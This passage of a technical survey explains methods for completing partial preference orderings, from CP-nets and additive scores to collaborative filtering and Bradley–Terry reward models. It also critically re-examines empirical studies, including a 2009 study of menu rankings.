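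Allowing shared levels also makes inference harder. Inference takes polynomial time when each level holds one criterion, but is coNP-complete when even two criteria can share a level, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Middle grounds between people

If two people contradict each other, no single ordering fits all their statements. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) uses hierarchical models to look for statements that both might accept. Its example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a car should save in an accident. One participant would save one adult and four children instead of two adults, three children and three dogs. Another would make the opposite choice. A possible middle ground is that, without the dogs, saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children.

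This follows from the first participant's view, because taking the dogs away can only make the second group less worth saving. It is compatible with the second participant's view if the dogs were the reason for that choice. George and Ozaki turn the idea into five requirements:

1. The middle ground is consistent and says something that could be false.
2. If the participants don't contradict each other, it is equivalent to all their statements together.
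3. Each statement in it is compatible with every single statement that any participant made.
4. Each statement in it follows from what at least one participant said.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the first four requirements.

Compatibility is a weak test because the second participant may have been thinking of the extra adult and not the dogs, and would then reject the proposed middle ground. We can't tell from what the participant said, so someone would have to ask.

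There can also be more than one middle ground. Suppose one diner cares more about the dish than the wine and more about the dessert than the coffee, while another has both priorities reversed. The first diner's statements imply that a good dish and dessert with poor wine and coffee are better than the opposite combination, and the second diner's statements imply the reverse. Each conclusion can belong to a middle ground because the third requirement tests it against the other diner's statements one at a time, even though those statements together rule it out. A middle ground can therefore match one person's view on a question where the other person clearly disagrees.

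Sometimes no middle ground exists. If one person cares only about the dish and another only about the wine, neither holds a view that could be added to the other's. For lexicographic models, a program can check whether a middle ground exists in polynomial time by testing two simple statements per attribute. George and Ozaki's method for constructing one can take exponential time, and they leave open whether a faster method exists.

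### Turning ceteris paribus statements into numbers

A program can also assign scores without assuming that they are additive. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) compiles statements about yes-or-no features into a utility function. If a menu is written as three digits, with 1 for fish, white wine and cake and 0 for their alternatives, "fish over meat" becomes 1∗∗ ≻ 0∗∗. The stars mark features that must be the same in both menus, so the pattern covers four pairs of menus.

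The program draws a graph with a point for every menu and an arrow from the better menu to the worse one in each pair. If the arrows form a loop, the statements are inconsistent. Otherwise, McGeachie and Doyle offer four ways to read scores from the graph:

| Function | Score of a menu |
|---|---|
| Minimizing | Length of the longest chain of arrows leading from it |
| Descendant | Number of menus it beats, directly or through a chain |
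| Maximizing | Length of the longest chain in the graph, minus the longest chain leading to it |
| Topological | Its place, counted from the bottom, in some strict ranking that keeps every comparison |

All four functions preserve the diner's stated preferences, but they treat unmentioned menus differently. The minimizing function gives every menu the lowest rank its comparisons allow, and the maximizing function gives it the highest. They therefore reproduce the two specificity principles for ceteris paribus statements. In the example where one principle put meat-white-cake in the second class and the other put it in the last, that menu scores 3 under the maximizing function and 0 under the minimizing one. The gap between two scores does not measure how strongly the diner feels.

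The graph doubles in size with each new feature. McGeachie and Doyle show that just four patterns can arrange all 16 combinations of four features in a single chain, and longer versions produce exponentially many arrows. But this ordering is lexicographic, so points of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would produce it without any graph. In a 2002 thesis on the same method, McGeachie reports that common independence conditions reduce the computation. Programs therefore tend to be efficient only when preferences have the kind of structure that additive models assume from the start.

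### Letting the model grow with the answers

Gilbert and colleagues begin with an additive function and add terms for combinations of features only when the answers require them. The diner whose wine depends on her dish could have a score of 2 for fish, −1 for white wine and an extra 3 for having both. Fish-white then scores 4, fish-red 2, meat-red 0 and meat-white −1, the same ordering her CP-net gave. With enough terms, such a function can represent any complete ordering.

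Several sets of terms may explain the same answers, so the program chooses the simplest. It first keeps the largest combination as small as possible, then uses as few terms as possible, and finally minimizes their combined size. If several sets are equally simple, it keeps them all and predicts a preference only if that preference holds for every one of these sets and every choice of scores that fits the answers.

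Gilbert and colleagues mention frozen yogurt as a possible use, and it shows why ties between explanations matter. Suppose a customer prefers mango to coconut. Two equally simple explanations are that she likes mango and that she dislikes coconut. The first implies that she would prefer a mixture of the two flavours to plain yogurt, and the second implies the opposite, so the program doesn't predict which of the two she would prefer.

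This caution can still fail if the diner has said only that she prefers meat-red to meat-white. The simplest explanation is that she dislikes white wine, so the program predicts that she also prefers fish-red to fish-white, the same mistake that an additive model makes. It will add a term for fish with white wine only after an answer contradicts the prediction. Choosing the simplest explanation is a sensible way to break ties, but it doesn't show that a person's tastes are simple.

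Gilbert and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people whose preferences had exactly the form it assumes. Its accuracy was almost always above 85% on the predictions it made about pairs of options that the simulated person rated differently. It made fewer predictions than its rivals, but did better on a combined measure when it had at least 170 known preferences to learn from.

They then used film ratings from 50 users of the website IMDb and described each film by eight genres. They compared their method with linear regression, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a film's rating from the ratings of the five most similar films.

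| Method | Pairs with a prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Linear regression | 100% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Growing model | 60% | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of predictions that were correct. Recall is the share of pairs with different ratings that the method ranked correctly. The growing model has much higher precision, mostly because it makes no prediction about films that people rated equally. Precision counts any prediction about such a pair as wrong, and linear regression and the support vector machine predicted a winner for every pair. When the ratings differed, these two methods picked the right film 90% and 92% of the time.

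That is still useful, since a program that ranks one of two equally good films above the other adds a preference the person didn't state. It is harder to judge how much evidence the method needs, because the paper gives two incompatible sizes for the sets of films the program learned from. When the program makes no prediction, it doesn't distinguish between a person who likes both films equally and one who has rated too few films to show a preference.

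## Completion from other people's preferences

A film site that has only a few of a user's ratings can predict the rest by using other people's ratings of the same films. Machine-learning researchers also call this preference completion. The specificity principles, CP-nets and additive scores use the diner's own statements, and assume something about what her statements or her silence mean, or about the form of her preferences. The machine-learning methods assume instead that people resemble each other. If most people who share her taste in fish also prefer white wine, the program predicts that she does too, even if she has never mentioned wine. It doesn't treat her silence as evidence for or against any menu.

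### A few shared patterns

Low-rank models assume that everyone's scores are mixtures of a few patterns. Suppose two patterns explain how diners score four dishes:

| Dish | Fish pattern | Meat pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 3 | 0 |
| Trout | 2 | 1 |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 |
| Steak | 0 | 3 |

Each diner gives the fish pattern a weight f and the meat pattern a weight m, so salmon is worth 3f to her, trout 2f + m, lamb f + 2m and steak 3m. If she says she prefers salmon to steak, f must be larger than m. That one answer settles all six pairs and ranks the dishes salmon, trout, lamb, steak.

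The program learns both the patterns and each person's weights from the comparisons, looking for those that together reproduce as many of everyone's comparisons as possible. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proved that the number of comparisons needed from each person is roughly proportional to the number of patterns. That number grows only slowly with the number of items, as long as there are at least as many people as items. Finding the best patterns exactly is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm holds the patterns fixed while it adjusts each person's weights, then holds the weights fixed while it adjusts the patterns, and repeats.

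They tested it on film ratings, which they turned into comparisons. The table compares personal rankings with a single ranking for everyone. Each is scored on how well it predicted users' favourite films by placing them near the top, where a score of 1 is perfect.

| Ratings known per user | Netflix, personal | Netflix, single | MovieLens, personal | MovieLens, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.713 | 0.761 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
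| 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.766 | 0.790 | 0.748 |

With 20 ratings per user, the site would have done better by giving everyone the same list. Personal rankings were clearly better than the shared list on both sets of films only when there were 100 ratings per user, far more than a restaurant could ask for.

Star ratings cause another problem, because one person's four stars may be another's three. *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings* (Gunasekar, Koyejo and Ghosh, 2016) therefore uses only the order of the ratings. Its method accepts any partial ranking without cycles, and tries to score each preferred item higher by at least a set margin. The method doesn't impose an order on films that someone rates equally. Many sets of scores satisfy these requirements, so the method completes the rankings by favouring a set that a few patterns can explain across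 the whole population.

### Copying people who agree

A program can also look for people who have agreed with the diner before and copy their answers. Katz-Samuels and Scott (2017), in *Nonparametric Preference Completion*, describe a method of this kind:

1. For a pair she hasn't compared, find people who have rated both items and enough other items in common with her.
2. Keep the people who agreed with her most often on other pairs.
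3. Take a majority vote among them, and toss a coin if the vote is tied or nobody qualifies.
4. After doing this for every open pair, rank the items by how many others each one beats.

The last step is necessary because separate votes on separate pairs can produce a cycle.

Katz-Samuels and Scott prove that as the number of users grows, the chance that the method gets any clear preference wrong approaches zero. They assume that people with similar underlying traits value items similarly, and that people with different traits disagree often enough for the method to detect it. They also assume that each person sees some difference between most items and rates enough of them.

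On Netflix data from users who had each supplied at least 50 ratings, the better of two versions of the method reached a Kendall's tau of 0.316, compared with 0.329 for the method of Gunasekar and colleagues. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties both methods would have ordered about two pairs in three correctly. Neighbour methods are easier to explain to users, though, and this one is unaffected by differences in rating scales. When the researchers gave each user a different scale, the tau of another neighbour method, which relied on the numerical ratings, fell from 0.327 to 0.180.

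The proof also assumes that people answer consistently. Suppose a diner chooses fish over meat 70% of the time. Someone with exactly her tastes will match her choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but someone who always chooses fish will match it 70% of the time. A program that counts agreements will therefore pick the person who always chooses fish over the person who shares her tastes. In *Near-Neighbor Methods in Random Preference Completion*, Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that this problem can persist however much data the program has. In their model, tastes lie along a line, and for most people in the outer half of the line, the program selects neighbours from near the ends.

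The proposed solution compares two people by how often each agrees with everyone else. The diner and her double each match a constant fish eater 70% of the time, while another constant fish eater matches that person every time. On Netflix data, this method consistently beat counting how often the two people agree with each other.

Similar items are easier to find than similar people, according to *Towards Non-Parametric Learning to Rank* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work. If two menus are nearly alike, about half of all diners should prefer each one, and a program can check this by counting. But two very different menus can also split diners evenly, so a program needs a further check to tell whether the menus are alike.

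### One score for everyone

The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each item x a single score r(x). The chance that someone prefers x to y depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Suppose three-quarters of diners prefer fish-white to fish-red, and two-thirds prefer fish-red to meat-red, but nobody has compared fish-white with meat-red. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, and odds of 2 to 1 to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. If meat-red scores 0, fish-red scores 0.69 and fish-white scores 1.79, which ranks all three menus. The odds multiply to 6 to 1, so the model predicts that 86% of diners would prefer fish-white to meat-red.

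The comparisons have to link all the items. If nobody has compared a cake menu with an ice cream menu, the program could raise every cake score by the same amount and fit the data equally well. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the amount of data a program needs depends on how well the comparisons connect the items and how far apart the scores are.

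A reward model, which developers use to train chatbots, usually completes preferences in this way. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a language model to give each reply a score, adjusting it to minimise this quantity, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(preferred reply beats rejected reply)

Finally, they train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The reward model calculates scores from the text, so it extends a finite set of human choices to a complete ranking of all possible replies to any prompt, including replies that nobody has compared or written yet. A standard reward model gives everyone the same ranking, like the single film ranking that Park and colleagues used for comparison.

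Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model's scores only have to put replies in the right order, and that an ordinary classifier can also learn to order them correctly.

### Cycles

A model that gives each option a single score cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose three diners rank menus A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three diners then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the data include each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three menus the same score.

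If the data include A against B ten times as often as the other pairs, with the same two-to-one results, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B third. That contradicts two of the three majorities, whereas the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that when the data don't fit the model, training finds the closest version of the data that does, weighting each pair in proportion to how often it appears. Whoever chooses which pairs to show people can therefore affect the ranking without changing anyone's answers.

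The model can fail to fit even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, a direct comparison of fish-white with meat-red would fit exactly only if the odds were 6 to 1. If they were 2 to 1, the order of the menus would be the same, but no scores would reproduce all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around every loop. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) provides a statistical test for such failures, which separates the part of the data that single scores can explain from a cyclic part. The cyclic part produces actual cycles only when it is large enough.

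Passing such a test doesn't show that the scores measure what people would prefer after careful thought. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that the Bradley–Terry model can perfectly fit the choices of inattentive raters who habitually favour short replies or familiar formats.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent all the majority preferences in a group if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of replies grows. The second result assumes that the raters' rankings come independently from a certain family of random models. It also covers only whether at least one cycle exists, and a single cycle among hundreds of replies might involve only replies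 that nobody would choose.

Some figures for actual cycles come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates don't measure how often people's preferences form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers one explanation for the models' cycles. A model may switch between several orderings, each free of cycles, so that a cycle appears only when researchers combine its answers.

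*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles largely as mistakes, and corrects or gives less weight to labels that conflict with a reward model trained to match human judgments. Its combination of human and AI labelling agreed with human judgments 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labelling alone. But if a cycle reflects a real disagreement, correcting it removes someone's preference. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead separates the cyclic part of the preferences from the rest and keeps both. It builds on a model that gives each reply several numbers, which allows A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A.

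A program that keeps the cycles has no ranking, so it needs another way to choose. In Nash learning, two language models compete to write the reply that people are more likely to prefer. For the three diners, the best strategy is to offer each menu a third of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues show that the best strategy is a mixture like this exactly when no reply has a majority over every other. If one does, even by 51% to 49%, the best strategy is always to give that reply.

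### Ties and incomparable answers

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a common workaround, which counts a tie as half a win for each side. Other models give ties their own probability. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives the formulas for one of these, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967. It requires a larger gap in scores for the same chance of a clear win, and a threshold sets how much larger. With a threshold of ln 2, two items with equal scores tie a third of the time, while fish-white and meat-red, with a gap of 1.79, tie only 17% of the time.

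Ties can be useful training data. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that reward models improved when some of the training pairs were tied. When all of them were tied, the models failed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every reply the same score. But raters don't agree on what counts as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie where another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed.

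All these models treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close. That makes sense for someone who likes both options equally, but not for someone who can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people generally can't mark two options as incomparable in the data used to align AI systems.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proposes accepting this answer and learning several utility functions instead of one. One option is clearly preferred to another only if it is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. With one function for the dish and another for the wine, fish with red wine and meat with white would stay unranked. This represents the diner's answer correctly but leaves the ordering incomplete.

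### Raters who disagree

Combining different people's comparisons can hide what kinds of people gave them. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers rank three menus in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. If each customer compares only one pair, the restaurant can't tell these situations apart, although B is nobody's favourite in the first and half the customers' favourite in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof that pairwise choices can't identify such hidden types, and that people have to rank at least three options to reveal them.

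Researchers have begun to collect data that show where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of replies to open-ended requests, with several people judging each reply or pair. They agreed much more on some examples than on others. A single score would hide this difference, since a reply that everyone finds acceptable can get the same score as one that half of them love and the rest hate.

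### Language models as predictors

A language model can predict a person's preferences from a short profile without an explicit database of other users. It still completes the profile from other people's preferences, because it learned from text by many people, but it can't list the people whose preferences it used.

The interview studies have produced weak results so far. GPT-5 predicted people's answers to dilemmas slightly less accurately than guessing the most common answer among the other participants. Interviews with homeowners predicted their rankings of marketing claims barely better than demographic and household details did.

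Part of the problem is that people are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 usable comparisons between AI replies from 87 people. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same reply 68% of the time. If their two answers were independent and their tastes hadn't changed, even a program that knew exactly how likely each person was to pick each reply would correctly predict only between 68% and 80% of their answers. The researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply "much better", because milder preferences were too inconsistent. Accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on close calls, which are often the comparisons a person leaves open.

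Other tests measure whether a model can use preferences that a person has already stated. For *PairPref* (2026), two people judged whether a stored preference was relevant in 400 new situations, and agreed in 99.25% of them. Ambiguity would therefore explain few of a model's mistakes about relevance, although the two agreed less on which replies were acceptable. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models given partial orders sometimes answered that a comparison was undetermined when it followed by transitivity from the ones they had.

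### Pulling unusual people towards the average

A common objection to all these methods is that they make unusual people look more typical than they are. Suppose 90% of the people who share a diner's stated tastes prefer white wine with fish. Predicting white for all of them gives the highest accuracy but is always wrong for the other 10%. In the film experiments, a single ranking for everyone beat personal rankings with 20 ratings per user, so a developer who cared only about average accuracy would choose the single ranking. The majority answer also slightly outperformed GPT-5 on the dilemmas, which gives developers the same incentive.

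But completion doesn't always pull people toward the average. With 100 ratings per user, personal rankings did better by a clear margin, which they couldn't have done by moving everyone to the average. Counting agreements can also push people away from the average, for example by matching a diner who usually eats fish with people who always do. These results are averages over all users, so they don't settle how well completion works for people with unusual preferences. A direct test would report accuracy separately for people who disagree with the majority.

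More answers from the diner don't always help. No mixture of the fish and meat patterns puts trout first, so a low-rank model with only those two patterns will never predict that trout is her favourite, even if she says so repeatedly. The program could add a third pattern for her, but if nobody else shares it, the program can't use it to predict how she ranks dishes she hasn't mentioned.

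## How well completed orderings match people's own

Film recommenders are easy to check, because a researcher can hide some of a user's ratings and see whether the program predicts them. Researchers have seldom checked the logical completion principles against people's own preferences in this way. *An introduction to reasoning over qualitative multi-attribute preferences*, a 2015 survey by Nunes, Miles and colleagues, compared methods from AI and database research on six criteria, such as the input each method needs and how long it takes to run, but none of the six was agreement with users' own rankings.

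In 2009, Da Silva Neves and Kaci tested how well completed orderings match people's own, and called their study the first empirical comparison of its kind. They concluded that the optimistic and pessimistic readings of preference statements fit people better than the strong and ceteris paribus readings, but their numbers don't support that conclusion well.

### Thirty students and eight menus

The participants were 30 first-year psychology students in Toulouse, all native French speakers with no training in logic. Working from a booklet, they imagined composing a meal in a restaurant and ranked the same eight menus as in the earlier examples. They then made 31 comparisons: all 28 pairs of menus, plus fish against meat, white wine against red, and cake against ice cream. They could answer that two options were equally good or incomparable, but the researchers discarded those answers.

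The researchers started from nine possible preference statements and their opposites, and kept the ones consistent with each student's answers. Three of the nine compared single items, such as preferring meat to fish, and six were conditional, such as preferring meat to fish when the wine is white. Each student ended up with three to seven statements, none of them in the student's own words.

A program then completed each student's statements under four readings. It ranked menus as high as possible for the optimistic reading and as low as possible for the pessimistic one. The strong and ceteris paribus readings work with either method, and the paper doesn't specify which one produced its results.

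| Result | Ceteris paribus | Strong | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose statements contradicted each other | 36.6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Average distance for the favourite menu | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Average distance over the whole ranking (19 students) | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.53 | 2.54 |

The distance is the difference between a menu's rank in the student's ordering and its rank in the program's. For a student's favourite menu, the distance is 0 if the program also ranks it first, alone or tied, and 1 if the program ranks one menu above it.

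### Contradictions

The first row of the table can't be right. The strong reading implies the ceteris paribus reading, so it must produce contradictions for at least as many students. But the paper reports contradictions for 11 students under the ceteris paribus reading and only 3 under the strong reading.

Swapping the two labels would remove the problem. It would also match the number of students in the last row, since 11 contradictions among 30 students leave 19. But the paper's text uses the same labels as its table, so the cause may be a program error. If the labels are swapped, ceteris paribus failed for only 10% of students, and its distance for favourites may be 0.83 rather than 1.5.

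The two zeros are less impressive than they look, because the optimistic and pessimistic readings require so little that they seldom lead to contradictions.

The strong and ceteris paribus readings can't accommodate general preferences with exceptions. If most of the students' contradictions came from such preferences, that is a reason to use one of the other two readings, at least for those students.

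The list of possible statements included some in which the preferred dish depended on the wine, and some in which the preferred dessert depended on the wine or the dish, but none in which the preferred wine depended on the dish. So if a student wanted white wine with fish and red with meat, no statement on the list could express that directly.

### Favourites and large top classes

A program that tied all eight menus would get a perfect score on favourites without predicting anything, because every student's favourite would be joint first, at a distance of 0.

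The optimistic and pessimistic orderings share this advantage to a lesser degree because they often contain large ties. Suppose a student states only that they prefer fish to meat, white wine to red, and cake to ice cream. Under the strong reading, these statements contradict each other. The other three readings produce orderings with very different shapes, and the last column of the table shows how each would score if the student had picked a favourite menu at random.

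| Reading | Menus in each class, from the top | Average number of menus ahead of a random favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 2.75 |
| Optimistic | 1, 7 | 0.88 |
| Pessimistic | 7, 1 | 0.88 |

The ceteris paribus distance is about three times the other two, even though a random favourite is unrelated to the orderings. In the study, it was about two and a half times as large. Many of the students had more statements than in this example, so their orderings had other shapes, and the example doesn't prove that ties explain the whole difference. But the study didn't correct for ties, so its results for favourites can't show which reading is closest to how people think.

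The pessimistic reading did significantly better than the strong one on favourites (p = 0.01), and the strong one did significantly better than ceteris paribus (p < 0.001). The optimistic and pessimistic readings didn't differ significantly. The significant results indicate that those distances probably differ by more than chance, but large ties could cause such differences.

The student counts are also inconsistent. The averages for favourites cover 26 students for ceteris paribus and 29 for strong, but removing the students with contradictions should have left 19 and 27. This may be because the algorithm fills classes from the top and, when it meets a contradiction, returns the classes it has already filled. A student's favourite could then have a place even if the program never finished the ordering.

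### Whole rankings

Comparing whole rankings uses more of the students' answers, and by this measure the four readings fit almost equally well. Ceteris paribus has the smallest average distance from the students' rankings and pessimistic the largest. The only significant difference that da Silva Neves and Kaci report is between strong and pessimistic (p = 0.036). They treat it as confirmation that the readings fall into two groups, but the strong reading had the smaller distance, which means it fit better than the pessimistic one.

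This doesn't show that the strong reading is best, because the comparison covers only the 19 students for whom every reading produced an ordering. It leaves out the students with contradictions. If those students had general preferences with exceptions, they are the people the optimistic and pessimistic readings should suit best.

All four readings seem barely better than chance, with an average distance of about 2.5 places. Two unrelated strict rankings of n items differ by (n² − 1)/(3n) places per item on average, which is 63/24, or 2.625, for eight menus.

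Ties make this benchmark inexact, because the distance depends on which rank tied menus receive. The next table compares a student's strict ranking with an ordering that has one menu in the first class, five in the second and two in the third, like the optimistic ordering worked out earlier from three statements. It first shows the case where the two agree on every pair of menus that the ordering doesn't tie, and then the case where they are unrelated.

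| Rank given to tied menus | Distance if they agree | Distance if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of menus ahead | 1.38 | 2.84 |
| Number of classes ahead | 2.38 | 2.72 |
| Average of the places they share | 0.88 | 2.47 |

The paper's description best fits the first method. If the researchers used it, a distance of 2.5 is much closer to an unrelated ordering than to full agreement. If they counted classes, 2.5 is somewhere in the middle. Students could also leave menus unranked, and shorter rankings have smaller distances by chance. A baseline calculated the same way from randomly shuffled rankings would have shown how 2.5 compares with chance.

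A poor score would be surprising, because the program's statements came from the students' own comparisons of the same eight menus it had to rank. The study therefore tested how much information is preserved when a program condenses someone's preferences into statements and expands them back into a ranking. It didn't test whether the program can predict a comparison the person hasn't made.

The study also did not test what people mean by "I prefer fish to meat", because the students never said it. The researchers discarded ties and incomparable pairs, so the remaining answers could not show whether a program was right to tie two menus or wrong to compare them at all.

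Kaci returned to the question with the psychologist Eric Raufaste in *A Psychological Analysis of Preference Semantics in Conditional Logics for Preference Representation* (2014), which again compared the readings by how closely they match human behaviour. They point out that the existing readings are based on philosophy and the logic of default reasoning, and that AI researchers had studied them mainly as algorithms.

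### Do people's choices fit a CP-net?

The 2004 paper *CP-nets* recommended its networks as a "relatively compact, intuitive, and structured" way to specify preferences. That description doesn't cover whether a network matches someone's choices. A US project listed in Grantome (2012), a database of research grants, set out to answer that question with laboratory experiments between 2012 and 2015.

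In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argue that experiments are needed because a model's success at predicting past choices isn't enough to show that it describes people's preferences. Researchers can introduce bias when they clean old data, or mistake a correlation for a cause. They may also test a model in a different setting from the one that produced the data. The paper describes in detail how to design a controlled experiment, mostly to show how many mathematical, psychological and ethical difficulties it involves.

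One approach is to ask people to draw the network themselves. Thomas Allen's 2016 tutorial *CP-nets* describes an experiment in which participants made choices and then had to "draw a map of how you made your decisions". The researchers had already explained the diagrams and tables with a sandwich example. These maps can show whether participants understand the notation. But participants may draw a tidier method than the one they used, so researchers need to check the maps against choices participants make later.

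Ζήτης (2018) combined the two kinds of evidence in *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη*, a master's thesis from the Open University of Cyprus. Participants built their own CP-nets in a graphical program and also chose between images, so that the choices could be used to test the networks. This is closer to what a restaurant or shop would need to know, because each network comes from the person rather than from the choices used to test it.

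A good match needs to be compared with what chance would produce, because CP-nets are flexible. A random ranking of the four dish and wine combinations would fit some CP-net without loops two-thirds of the time. According to Allen's tutorial, there are 12 possible networks for two yes-or-no attributes, 488 for three and 481,776 for four. A researcher who searches all of them for the best match to a few answers may find a good match by chance.

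Researchers also have to decide how to score a model that is partly right. Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, and wants white wine with fish and red with meat. The program correctly records the preference for fish, but records a preference for white wine with both dishes. Of the six pairs of dish and wine combinations, its network ranks four correctly and one incorrectly, and doesn't rank the other. An all-or-nothing measure would count this as a failure, while another measure that Allen discusses would count the changes needed to correct the network, in this case one. These measures can rank two models differently, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

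Suitable data are scarce. Allen reported in a tutorial that no databases of people's CP-nets existed, and in a thesis from the same year, *CP-nets*, that data from human subjects choosing among combinations of attributes weren't readily available. Learning algorithms have received more attention. For instance, in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, Michael and Papageorgiou presented the first empirical study of an algorithm that learns CP-nets.

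Gimenez and Mengin (2024) used a newer and much larger source, sales of three Renault car models. They learned CP-nets from 80% of the sales and tested them on the other 20%. For each test car, the program took the features in random order and predicted each one from those already known. With buyers divided into three groups by the kind of car they bought, the CP-nets predicted 88% to 93% of the features correctly. When the program picked one of the three groups at random, accuracy fell to between 63% and 75%.

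The CP-nets did better than lexicographic trees, which compare cars on one feature at a time but can vary the order of the features. Bayesian networks, which represent how often features occur together, were more accurate than CP-nets on two of the models but did not finish within 72 hours on the third.

Unlike the menu study, this test uses cases the program hasn't seen. But Gimenez and Mengin acknowledge that advertising, special offers or a missing option may have led people to buy something other than their favourite. The results also don't show how any one buyer would rank two cars she rejected.

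### Testing one attribute at a time

Psychologists have tested lexicographic rules more directly, usually with gambles. They often study a version called a lexicographic semiorder, in which a person ignores small differences on the most important attribute and moves on to the next.

This rule can produce cycles. Suppose a diner looks at price first but ignores differences of less than £5, and three meals cost £20, £24 and £28, with the food improving as the price rises. She prefers the £24 meal to the £20 one, and the £28 meal to the £24 one, because the food is better and the price difference is only £4. But she prefers the £20 meal to the £28 one, because it is £8 cheaper. No complete ordering can reproduce all three choices.

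Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people made circular choices like these between specially designed gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that the finding remained controversial because Tversky's statistical analysis couldn't properly separate people with circular preferences from people with ordinary preferences who made mistakes. The analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true ordering.

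Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, devised tests that don't depend on cycles. One tests for priority dominance, which means that if the most important attribute decides a choice, no change to the other attributes should reverse it. Another tests whether two changes that are each too small to reverse a choice can reverse it together.

The second test is easy to apply to menus. Suppose a diner chooses fish with red wine and ice cream over meat with white wine and ice cream, and also over meat with red wine and cake. Neither white wine nor cake alone is enough to make her give up fish. If she then prefers meat with white wine and cake to the same fish menu, the two together outweigh fish. No lexicographic rule can produce these choices, but an additive model can if fish is worth 3 points and white wine and cake are worth 2 each.

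In four studies, Birnbaum found that people systematically violated priority dominance and that most combined attributes. Very few showed the cycles that one well-known lexicographic rule predicts. These results are strong evidence against lexicographic rules as a general model of choices between gambles. They are weaker evidence about menus, where someone may refuse meat whatever comes with it, but the same tests would work there.

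Comparing several models on the same people is more informative than testing one alone. *Rationality or irrationality of preferences?* (Guo, 2018) compares lexicographic semiorders and a similarity-based rule with models in which every person has a strict, transitive ranking. A program that completes orderings should likewise be compared with other models, including an additive model and a single ranking for everyone.

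### What a decisive test would need

A better study of completion would first ask people what they prefer and record their answers in their own words. It would use at least two forms of question, because preference reversals show that the form can change the answer. Before seeing a participant's other answers, the researchers would settle on an interpretation of each statement and compute an ordering from it.

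They would then ask about pairs that the statements leave open. Only these pairs test the completion principle, since pairs that follow from the statements test the reading. The menu study changed the reading and the principle together when it compared optimistic with pessimistic orderings. The ceteris paribus reading avoids this because it works with either specificity principle. In the earlier example, the two principles ordered three pairs in opposite ways, and those pairs would be the most useful ones to ask about.

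If one principle were right 60% of the time on such pairs, researchers would need about 190 answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the 5% significance level. At three answers per person, that means about 65 people, or more if each person's answers tend to favour the same principle. The 30 students in Toulouse would have been too few, though larger menus would supply more pairs per person.

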